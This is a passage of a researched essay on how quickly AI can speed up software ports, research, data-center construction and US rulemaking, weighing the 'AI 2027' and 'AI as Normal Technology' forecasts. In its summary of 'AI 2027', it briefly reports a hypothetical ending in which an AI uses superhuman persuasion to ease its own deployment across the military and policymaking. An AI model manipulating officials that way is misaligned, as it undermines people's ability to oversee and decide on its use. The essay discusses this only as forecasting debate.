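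The agents spent less time writing the code than getting it to work. According to the hourly log in Sumner's article, they added about 796,000 lines on May 4 alone. None of that code worked yet, so they had to fix about 16,000 errors that the Rust compiler reported, get the program to start, and work through the failing tests, which took most of the remaining time.

The computing cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, though nobody can check that estimate. He adds that the team would never have stopped its other work for a year, so the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the bugs one by one. He also discloses that he has an interest in the story, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the work.

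Even so, the port is impressive, and the nature of the task helps explain it. The old program already defined what the new one should do, so nobody had to negotiate the requirements. Bun's developers had written its tests in a language other than Zig or Rust, so the same tests could check either version. On one Linux system, the 60,624 tests contained almost 1.4 million individual checks. The agents could therefore find out whether a change worked without asking anyone. They could also work in parallel because the code was already divided into files.

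Sumner also had the authority to accept the result. Once every test passed, he tried some commands on his own computer and pressed the merge button. Grogan-Avignon and Wang's team lacked that authority, so its application waited a year for other teams to agree. A planning officer has no tests that can prove an extension acceptable and can't skip the neighbors' comments.

Sumner writes that he was not yet confident enough to release the Rust version of Bun when it was merged, and it went through 11 rounds of AI security review after the merge. Claude Code began using the Rust version on June 17, almost five weeks after the merge. Anthropic owned both programs, so it didn't need an outside customer to agree. On July 19, the programmer Willison noted that the latest regular release of Bun was still the one from May 12, two days before the merge. The Rust version was available only in a test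 channel for early users, so people who relied on regular releases had by then waited six times as long as the port took.

### How often OpenAI's agents need help

Research has fewer ready-made tests than translating code between programming languages does, and agents doing research still depend on people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Even a brief intervention can add hours, since an agent that needs an answer at midnight may have to wait until morning. But the count doesn't show how long people took to respond or how much work each intervention required.

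The figure covers only successes, so it doesn't measure how often agents fail. OpenAI used another AI agent to judge the outcomes and excluded tasks with uncertain results. If success is easier to recognize in simple tasks, the remaining sample may make agents look more independent than they are.

OpenAI also calculates that by mid-August 2026 its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that works all night on a bad idea raises the number as much as one that makes a discovery. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments each, but the company's computing power had grown too. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than these measures, because the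 tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time.

It also reports that researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and that one team has stopped holding help sessions because attendance fell. If an agent can answer at once, a researcher doesn't have to wait for a colleague to be free. This could shorten projects considerably, but the number of requests doesn't show by how much.

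OpenAI chose and collected these figures itself, and it has no comparison group of similar researchers working without agents. People's impressions can't substitute for one, because the developers in METR's first trial believed AI was helping them when it was slowing them down. A better test would time similar projects with and without agents, from the first idea to the decision to use the result. METR's experience suggests many researchers would refuse to join the group working without agents.

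## Slow adoption or rapid automation

OpenAI's researchers can start using a new agent almost as soon as their company builds it. Hospitals and ministries take longer, and forecasters disagree about how much longer. Two works from April 2025 have come to represent the two ends of this debate. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect large effects to take decades. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predict that within ten years superhuman AI will have changed the world more than the Industrial Revolution did.

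### From invention to ordinary use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the development and spread of a technology into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or company decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use, which may require new norms, laws and ways of running a company. AI helps or harms people mainly once somebody deploys it, so a sudden advance in methods doesn't bring an equally sudden change in society.

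Narayanan and Kapoor argue that something limits the speed of every stage. In research, scientists crowd around popular ideas. They cite an analysis of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But their argument doesn't depend on this limit on research, since they think the later stages would be slow even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

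Products take time to build because developers have to learn from real use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but building them took more than two decades because each version had to be safe enough for the road before it could collect more experience. Much of an organization's knowledge is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this learning in each industry, and sometimes in each organization.

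Where mistakes can do serious harm, caution slows diffusion further. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly flagging cases that doctors had already noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. This is good evidence of caution in decisions about individuals, but it doesn't measure how long institutions will take to trust agents with paperwork.

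In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that some delays are much less predictable than others. People change their habits slowly but fairly steadily. Reforming an institution may require many parties to agree, and they may not agree for a very long time. US air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone can see the problems this causes.

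### Does the comparison with electricity hold?

Their main historical example is electricity. The economic historian Paul David found that electric generators barely affected productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from switching to electricity until they rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also required different training, more autonomy for workers and a lot of experimentation.

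Computers also needed reorganization before they paid off, even though a company can release software to millions of existing machines in a day without anyone rewiring a building. According to an article published by the IMF (2025), companies had to reshape their administration to benefit from information technology, as they had once moved workers into factories to benefit from steam. Grogan-Avignon and Wang's application was software too, and it still had to wait for other departments.

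Narayanan and Kapoor think that instant release has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, but one of their own examples suggests that it can sometimes do more. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Then GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, and use rose dramatically even though users hadn't learned anything new. A company that controls a popular product can therefore remove some barriers immediately, but it can't change outside approval requirements, such as those for a building permit.

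The comparison with electricity is weakest as a guide to how long reorganization will take. AI agents can rewrite the software an office depends on, as they did with Bun, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. A company can also try a new workflow in one team and go back if it fails, which is harder with walls and heavy machinery. And an AI system that could take over a whole job would need less reorganization than one that does a few tasks. The history of electricity is good reason to expect that institutions will have to change before AI speeds them up much, but not that the change will take 40 years, as it did with electricity. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly argues that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

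### Automating AI research first

Kokotajlo and colleagues start with the AI industry, where agents face the fewest of these barriers. In their scenario, AI companies use coding agents to speed up their own research, and the better agents that result speed it up further.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander distinguishes two sets of bottlenecks. A shortage of computing power could limit AI research, while regulations and the time it takes to build factories could limit automation in the rest of the economy. If both sets persist, AI improves a little, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and then improves again, in a cycle that lasts decades. In *AI 2027*, research overcomes its bottlenecks first, so superintelligent AI exists before most of the economy has changed. It then starts to tackle the bottlenecks in factory construction and regulation.

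Kokotajlo and colleagues expect AI to be deployed because powerful people will want it. In one ending of their scenario, as summarized by its publisher, the AI Futures Project, the AI performs superbly on tests while the United States is racing China, so the US government deploys it throughout the military and among policymakers. The AI uses its superhuman skill at persuasion to smooth the rollout, but officials need little persuading because they already want to deploy it. The government then has it mass-produce robots. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, the arms race overrides public objections, and AI has automated most of the economy by about 2029.

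A race could well persuade a government to waive its own rules, but it is less clear why it would lead thousands of hospitals, councils and companies to all reorganize within a couple of years, unless superintelligent AI can solve that problem too. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticize such forecasts for treating AI as a solvent that dissolves the faults of human institutions and leaves only progress.

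### How fast the scenario is coming true

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at about 70–90% of the speed in the scenario *AI 2027*. The next big milestone it tracks is the "Automated Coder", AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's speed, or in early 2028 at 60%.

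The group also has a simple model that doesn't rely on the scenario. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The model assumes that the gain, u − 1, doubles at regular intervals:

time to milestone = doubling time × log₂((u at milestone − 1) / (u today − 1))

Kokotajlo's central guesses are that u is 2 today, that it must reach 20, and that the gain (u − 1) doubles every five months. This requires 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder at about May 2028. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of METR's latest results, as roughly a lower bound for u today. Starting from there, the same formula gives spring 2030. If the gain keeps doubling, even a large disagreement about how much AI helps today moves the date by only about two years.

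The argument depends mostly on that assumption, and the evidence for it is thin. Anthropic employees estimated their speed-up from AI at 1.25 times in one survey and four times in another seven months later. The first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code, while the second is a different kind of average. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that employees may exaggerate, but argues that the trend would still be steep unless they exaggerate more each time. Its forecasters also use longer doubling times than the survey figures imply.

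The forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. They also concern programming at AI companies, and the group's predictions about the wider world have been less accurate. *AI 2027* predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group has seen no sign of this. The group also predicted that public attention to AI would increase, but the survey it chose to measure this shows no increase. It calls this its biggest error. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which was remarkably accurate about the technology but not about its social effects, as he has conceded. This is a problem for the second half of the *AI 2027* scenario, because rapid deployment depends on how governments and the public react.

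Even so, the two sides agree in a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that AI will behave much like other technologies until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work together at least as well as top human experts. They also agree that if strong AGI arrives within a decade, nothing about it will be normal. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that a laboratory could build it by automating research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI would need long experience in the real world, which no design improvement can replace, but they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

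### Five limits on what intelligence can do

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects both the idea that AI would transform the world overnight and the idea that greater intelligence would add very little. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Some tasks would still benefit little from more intelligence, he argues, just as an air force that has run out of planes doesn't benefit from more pilots. He lists five limits on what such a system could achieve and suggests ways around some of them.

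| Limit | Example | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on animals can take months | Learn the same things from cells in a dish |
| Missing data | Physicists can't tell which of their theories is right | Build a bigger particle accelerator sooner |
| Complexity | Chaotic systems are almost impossible to predict far ahead | None suggested |
| Human constraints | Clinical trials must meet legal requirements | Improve the trial system, or create jurisdictions with less bureaucracy |
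| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Amodei expects most of these limits to be tight at first and to loosen as AI finds ways around them, but he thinks some never will. His best evidence comes from biology, where he used to work. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in the field. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Slow experiments caused little of that delay, so more or better researchers might have realized this much earlier.

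A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei concedes too much, because nobody can be confident that a bottleneck will remain after far more thought than humanity has ever given it. That is a fair point about experiments and data, but human constraints are different because some of them exist to protect people. A faster test in a dish may provide the same knowledge as a slow one in animals. But if a company moves its trial to a place with fewer rules, it gets approval sooner and the patients may lose a safeguard.

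### When technology speeds up and people don't

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats slow institutions as part of the danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, while AI systems become about ten times as efficient to run each year. The amount of research that AI can do could therefore grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% a year for human research. Once AI does as much research as people do, the total would rise extremely quickly, and they think this could fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years.

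To show what this would be like, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. People walk on the Moon in 1929, and scientists go from discovering nuclear fission to testing a bomb in about 200 days. If people also thought and acted ten times as fast, history would simply play out sooner. But people still sleep, read and talk at the usual speed, and parliaments meet on their usual schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the real century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. In the correction window, H shrinks much more than D, C and E.

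Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that slow adoption would hold back AI's dangers along with its benefits, because an invention changes little until people use it. This is true of a technology that is dangerous only when millions of people use it. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about new bioweapons and drone swarms, which need only a few users. If most institutions take 20 years to adopt AI, their slowness doesn't protect them from a group that adopts it in a month, and it may leave them without AI tools to defend themselves.

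### Counting users and counting use

Both camps claim that adoption figures support them. They can do so because different figures measure different stages, as Narayanan points out in the slide deck *AI as Normal Technology*. Benchmarks measure methods, trials with professionals measure products, surveys measure early adoption, and economic statistics measure lasting change.

The share of US firms that reported using AI, on the broader version of the Census Bureau's question, rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. If the share continues to rise by half a percentage point a month, half of all firms will use AI in a little under five years. If it continues to grow at the same percentage rate instead, that will take less than three years. However, a firm counts as a user whether AI handles most of its insurance claims or one employee uses it to write emails.

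McKinsey (2026) found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Large companies are adopting agents quickly, but the survey doesn't show that more of them are earning money from AI. McKinsey advises companies on AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

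A third measure of adoption is the share of working hours that involve AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use amounted to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. These figures can both be true because many people may use AI for only a small part of their week. Suppose that in an office of 100 people who each work 40 hours a week, 40 people use AI for two hours a week each. Then 40% of the staff use AI, but only 2% of the office's working hours involve it. If those 40 people used it for 20 hours a week each, the share of hours would rise to 20% with no new users.

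The estimate is two years old, from when few people used agents. Working hours are also a less useful measure for agents, because much of what they do takes little human time. Spending may reflect their use better. The AI Futures Project reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, which would be unlikely if use were shallow and barely changing. But this is one company's revenue, and customers can spend a lot on agents without making decisions any sooner.

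What people use AI for also matters. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but many of the uses were routine, such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% used it for help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

### Where the predictions differ

In their joint statement, both sides said that AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They also said that they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore still be right if AI scores well on benchmarks, as could Kokotajlo and colleagues if it fails at simple tasks.

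Other observations would be more informative. The predictions below follow from the two causal arguments, although neither side has stated them in exactly this way.

| Observation | Slow adoption | Rapid automation |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over nearly all programming at AI companies | Research speeds up somewhat, until experiments, data or computing power limit it | Research speeds up sharply and keeps accelerating |
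| An office gives agents whole jobs but keeps its old procedures | Elapsed time barely falls | Elapsed time falls a lot |
| Much better models appear | Hospitals and agencies take about as long as before to trust them with serious decisions | The delay before they do so gets shorter with each generation |
| A general-purpose assistant goes on sale | Each organization has to adapt it and learn how to use it | It works well almost anywhere from the first day |

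Narayanan has accepted a version of the last test. According to a participant in the forum discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, he said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026.

The timing makes it hard to wait for proof of which side is right. Both sides expected the world of early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, although Kokotajlo and colleagues only barely agreed. If Kokotajlo and colleagues are right about what comes next, the first clear evidence will be a sharp acceleration of research inside AI companies, where outsiders can see very little. The joint statement calls for companies to share information about AI capabilities and safety incidents quickly with the public, and it warns that a rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic. Adoption surveys would give no warning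 of such an improvement, because they count only the AI that customers already have.

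## Factories, grid connections and equipment

Even a company that automates its own research needs chips, buildings and electricity to run its AI. Data centers, which house the servers AI runs on, are a good test of how far AI can speed up physical projects, because the companies behind them have plenty of money, every reason to hurry and some of the best AI tools available. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report for the International Energy Agency, Spencer and Singh (2026) conclude that shortages of equipment and grid connections make the fastest scenarios for data-center growth less likely in the next few years, despite booming investment.

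### The longest chain in a data center project

A developer first secures a site, then applies for building permits and, at the same time, asks the grid operator for a connection. The operator's engineers study whether the network can safely carry the extra load and which upgrades it would need. Once they sign an agreement, the operator extends the grid to the site, and the developer orders large transformers to lower the grid's high voltage. Meanwhile, builders put up the halls and install servers and cooling. Finally, engineers switch everything on and test it.

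Construction is often not the slowest step in a data center project. According to *AI data centers*, by the research institute Epoch AI, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the projects Epoch AI tracks with satellite images and permits. Epoch AI starts counting when land clearing or construction begins, so these figures leave out any time spent earlier on permits, grid studies and equipment orders.

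Because some steps overlap, adding up their durations would overstate the total. Project planners look for the critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that each have to wait for the one before. They calculate when each step can end:

earliest finish = the step's own duration + the latest finish among the steps it depends on

The example below uses 30 months for transformers, in line with current delivery times. It uses five months for installation because Epoch assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation. The other durations are invented.

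| Step | Has to wait for | Duration in months | Finished by month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the site | Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Get building permits | Site | 9 | 12 |
| Grid study and agreement | Site | 18 | 21 |
| Construct the building | Permits | 14 | 26 |
| Install servers and cooling | Building | 5 | 31 |
| Extend the grid | Grid agreement | 18 | 39 |
| Order and receive transformers | Grid agreement | 30 | 51 |
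| Switch on and test | All other steps | 3 | 54 |

The steps would take 100 months if done one after another, but they take 54 because some overlap. The longest chain of steps runs from the site through the grid study and the transformers to the final test. The building is ready 20 months before the transformers arrive.

| Change to the plan | Total in months |
|---|---|
| None | 54 |
| Permits and construction take half as long | 54 |
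| Grid study takes 6 months instead of 18 | 42 |
| Developer orders transformers as soon as it has the site | 42 |
| Faster grid study and early order together | 36 |

Ordering transformers early saves as much time as the faster study, but it is risky. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* notes that manufacturers design large transformers for each project, so a developer who orders before the study ends may get the wrong ones.

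### Why transformers and turbines take years

Spencer and Singh put the average wait for transformers at two to three years. The largest units can take up to four years, according to PwC analysts cited in ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). In a survey from the second quarter of 2025, reported by Power Magazine, waits averaged 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power plants to the grid.

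Most of the wait for a transformer is probably queueing rather than manufacturing. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* reports that transformers took around 50 weeks to arrive in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. If making one takes no longer than it used to, buyers spent at least 70 of the 120 weeks waiting for a place on the production line or for scarce materials. Demand had outgrown the factories. For the transformers that connect power plants to the grid, it rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025.

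Developers who want to generate their own electricity face a similar queue for gas turbines. The lead time for a new combined-cycle gas plant, the most efficient common type, rose from three and a half years in 2023 to five in 2025, according to BloombergNEF data cited by Oil & Gas 360 (2026). An executive at the manufacturer Mitsubishi Power also gives a lead time of five years for turbines in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). In July, its competitor GE Vernova was already taking reservations for 2031, according to Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026). Three months later, GE Vernova's orders and reservations had reached 122 gigawatts (GW), roughly the output of 122 large nuclear reactors, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026).

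Siemens Energy told S&P Global that customers willingly pay extra for faster delivery. A buyer who pays to move up the queue delays another buyer, and the total number of turbines stays the same until manufacturers expand. Manufacturers are expanding, and Spencer and Singh expect the physical limits on data centers to ease after 2030.

### Waiting for the grid

Grid connections can take five to ten years in many places, according to Spencer and Singh. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tracks requests to connect new power plants and batteries in the United States. It found that the median time from request to signed agreement was well over three years in 2025, and the time from request to operation was more than five, the American Public Power Association reports. The laboratory's figures don't cover data centers, but data centers and power projects put pressure on the same system of studies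 and approvals.

Many developers ask for grid connections they will never use. By the end of 2025, only 13% of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2020 was running, and developers had withdrawn 75%. In Texas, large electricity users, mainly data centers, had requested connections for more than 230 GW by January 2026, although the state's demand has never exceeded 85 GW.

The US queues have begun to move faster. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by Interconnection.fyi, a data company that works with the laboratory, found that projects completed in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years in 2025. Developers who gave up did so after 21 months instead of 35. Interconnection.fyi credits federal reforms from 2023 that were meant to remove weak projects earlier. The laboratory thinks it is too soon to judge their full effect.

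Many grid operators have also started using AI and other automation for their studies. The laboratory hasn't published a measurement of the time this saves, and it wants to keep assessing the reforms and programs. Isolating AI's effect will be difficult because operators changed their rules and software during the same few years.

Judging by the medians, AI could save at most about three of the five years, and only if it eliminated the whole wait for an agreement. It probably can't, because developers also need time to decide whether to continue. In 2026, one group of developers withdrew 126 projects after Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, gave them their first study results. Withdrawals can change which upgrades the remaining projects need, so engineers may have to repeat parts of the study. Faster software would shorten each repetition, which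 could be its most useful contribution.

### Chip factories and the memory shortage

A data center also needs chips, and Spencer and Singh estimate that a new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation. In *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), John VerWey of Georgetown University found that chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 654 days from the start of construction to production in Taiwan, and 736 days in the United States. The US average rose to 918 days in the 2010s. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC took about three and a half years, from 2021 to late 2024, for its first large factory in Arizona, and partly blamed a shortage of workers who could install the equipment.

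The tightest shortage in 2026 is in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors quickly. Making it takes three times as much factory capacity as making the same amount of ordinary memory. Demand is also rising, since a leading AI system had less than 150 gigabytes in 2023 and should have more than 1,000 by 2027. Manufacturers' stocks fell from almost four months' supply in late 2024 to about three weeks' supply a year later. Analysts cited by Spencer and Singh estimate that memory production can support at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027.

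Spencer and Singh expect the shortage to last until at least late 2027. SK Hynix, one of the largest producers, expects it to last through 2030. The company benefits if customers sign long contracts, but it also knows its own order book. The two forecasts are compatible if demand keeps growing while the next factories are being built.

### How xAI built Colossus in 122 days

Elon Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus data center, in Memphis, Tennessee, much faster than these lead times suggest. In October 2024, Nvidia, which supplied the site's 100,000 processors, announced that construction had taken 122 days and that training had begun 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived.

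But xAI started with a former Electrolux appliance factory, which already had walls, a roof and an electricity supply. Musk said in a 2025 talk that the supply was only 15 megawatts, a tenth of what xAI needed, so the company rented gas generators on trailers. It also rented about a quarter of the mobile cooling equipment in the United States, and used batteries from Tesla, another of Musk's companies, to smooth out sudden changes in power demand.

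xAI saved time mostly by using things that others had already built. In the 54-month example, its approach would remove the need to construct a building and postpone the wait for the grid, leaving mostly installation and testing. Epoch usually allows 150 days to fit out a finished building, so xAI's 122 days was quick but not extraordinary, although few companies had ever installed so many processors at once.

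Other companies can copy this only while suitable buildings and rental equipment last. Four projects as large as Colossus would have used up all the mobile cooling in the country. Permanent gas plants on site are not an easy substitute. Spencer and Singh calculate that a data center without a grid connection needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand, and they doubt that on-site generation is faster at scale while turbines are scarce.

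### What AI and robots could shorten

AI can help most with design, grid studies and scheduling, which are largely calculation and paperwork. In the example, scheduling software could warn the developer in the first month that the transformers will delay everything else. AI could also help operators carry more power over existing lines, so some projects wouldn't have to wait for new lines. Some data centers can connect sooner by agreeing to use less power when the grid is under strain, which requires a new kind of contract but less new equipment.

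Building factories and grid connections still depends on physical work and hands-on training. Concrete takes time to harden regardless of the software used, and engineers commonly test its strength after 28 days. Large transformers can weigh hundreds of tons, and crews still have to move them by ship, rail or special truck. AI may help teach electricians, but they also need practice on real equipment.

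The case for expecting more depends on robots. If AI could control them well enough to do factory and construction work, companies could add labor without spending years training people, and some robots could help make more robots. Spencer and Singh report a surge in patents that combine robotics and AI. Industrial humanoid robots cost at least $100,000, but some manufacturers aim for $20,000 to $30,000. Humanoid robots can also work in spaces designed for people, so a company may not have to rebuild its factory first.

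Companies installed about 550,000 industrial robots in 2024, and the annual number has stayed fairly steady so far. Some mobile robots run for only one or two hours on a charge. To work a full shift, they would need batteries that store about twice as much energy for their weight, which would take about ten years at the current rate of improvement. AI might speed up battery research, and workers can already swap batteries in some settings.

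Batteries matter less for robots that stay in one place, because they can plug into the wall. Robots may therefore help transformer and turbine factories before they help much on building sites. Asianet Newsable's *GEV Stock Gains After CEO Signals ‘Durable Demand’* reports GE Vernova's chief executive as saying that automation and robotics in its factories are helping it meet demand, but gives no production figures. Even very capable robots would take time to relieve the shortage, because companies would first have to build them and the factories that make their parts.

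### Actions that need no new hardware

These lead times slow actions that require new hardware, but not payments, dismissals, benefit cuts or software changes that an organization makes through its existing systems.

Suppose a government wants an AI system to decide who qualifies for a disability benefit. If it has to build a data center first, opponents may have several years to find out about the plan and challenge it. If it rents space in an existing data center, there is no construction to alert them. Once the system is connected to the payment software, officials could change a rule on Monday and stop thousands of payments on Friday, and many recipients would first learn of the change when their money didn't arrive.

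Even when an action needs new hardware, the delay protects people only until the hardware is running. A company can then switch a data center to another use by changing the software, and it can get more work out of the same machines. Spencer and Singh report that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Some of this comes from better chips, but software has produced some of the largest and fastest gains. A company waiting for its next data center can therefore still expand what its AI does, although agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

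Long lead times also make physical damage harder to repair. If a faulty command or a cyberattack destroys a large transformer and the utility has no spare, it has to order a new one and join the same queue as the data centers.

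## Permits, regulations and laws

In the United States, a federal agency usually can't change a regulation within days, because it must first announce the proposed change and consider public comments. AI can draft the announcement in minutes, but that leaves most of the other steps unchanged. Building permits are often slow because applications are incomplete, and AI has helped more with that problem.

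### How a US regulation is made

A regulation, or rule, is binding law that an agency writes under powers granted by Congress. The agency first drafts a proposal with the new text and a preamble that explains the legal basis, the reasons and the expected costs. Its lawyers and economists review the draft. If the rule is significant, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, reviews it too. The agency then publishes the proposal and invites comments. It must respond to those comments in a way that isn't arbitrary before it issues the final rule, according to a summary of the procedure by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. OIRA normally reviews the final version as well. The rule takes effect some time after publication, and people it harms can ask a court to strike it down.

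The law fixes only some of the waiting periods in US federal rulemaking. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs the process, sets no minimum length for the public comment period. An executive order from 1993 recommends at least 60 days for most proposals, but a president can change that order without Congress. A final rule normally can't take effect until 30 days after publication, or 60 if it is a major rule. The 30-day wait doesn't apply to rules that lift a restriction. Agencies can also skip the comment period if they have "good cause", such as an emergency, although a court may later rule that they didn't.

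The table shows how much time AI might save on an ordinary rule. All the durations are invented except the wait at the end and the 30 days for drafting with AI, which is a goal of the US Department of Transportation (DOT).

| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and internal review | 180 | 30 | No legal minimum, but weak reasons can lose in court |
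| White House review | 60 | 60 | No legal minimum; OIRA normally has up to 90 days |
| Public comment | 60 | 60 | The executive order, and the time people need to respond |
| Answering comments and writing the final rule | 120 | 30 | No legal minimum, but a court can object if the agency ignores important comments |
| Second White House review | 60 | 60 | As above |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | 30 | 30 | Legal minimum, with exceptions |
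| Total | 510 | 270 | |

AI nearly halves the total time in this example. But even if it did all the drafting and answering instantly, the process would still take 210 days. White House review takes up more than half of that time, and it could also become faster if OIRA used AI or the president told it to hurry.

A finished draft of a rule change can wait months for review and public comment. According to Mondaq's *HUD Proposes To Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule*, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) sent the White House a draft in early August 2025 to drop its rule on housing policies that have a discriminatory effect even if nobody intended one, and the review was still going on four months later. HUD then published a proposal, with comments due by February 13, 2026. Even though the president had publicly called for the change, more than six months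 passed between the end of the initial drafting and the end of the comment period, and faster drafting would not have shortened that time.

### Drafting rules with Gemini

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that DOT planned to write regulations with Google's AI model Gemini. According to notes from a staff meeting, its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that a draft shouldn't take Gemini more than 20 minutes and that the department should be able to get from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days. Those 30 days don't include the White House review. He also said that the department wanted rules that were "good enough" and didn't need very good ones.

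DOT had demonstrated the tool to more than 100 employees in December 2025. The presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule. But one employee recalled that the document lacked the legally binding text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

Under the presenter's plan, employees would catch Gemini's mistakes, but DOT has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the start of Trump's second term, including more than 100 attorneys. If Gemini produces many more drafts and fewer lawyers check them, the drafts will either wait longer or get less attention, as happened with code review at the software firm that He and colleagues studied.

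ProPublica's only example of AI being used to draft a rule is an aviation rule that the Department of Transportation had not yet published. One unpublished draft can't show whether AI shortens the whole rulemaking process, let alone whether it produces good rules.

In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026), a lawyer who writes about AI in government suggests that agencies could use the same tools more carefully, by having AI review the research literature, set out competing views and look for weaknesses in a draft. This might not save as many days on drafting, but it would give an agency a better chance of noticing a bad argument before its opponents did.

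### The plan to delete half of all federal rules

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the team that Elon Musk led at the start of Trump's second term, planned to use an AI tool to analyze around 200,000 federal regulations so that the government could eliminate half of them by January 2026, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which cites the Washington Post. At the Department of Housing and Urban Development, the tool had already made decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks. An employee there said that it had made several errors.

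FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes one such tool, SweetREX, which would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule. Attorneys would review the recommendations, and HUD staff would make the final decision. But the instructions made deletion "the default case", and employees had to enter their reasons in a spreadsheet if they disagreed, but not if they agreed. This probably speeds up the review, though partly by discouraging objections.

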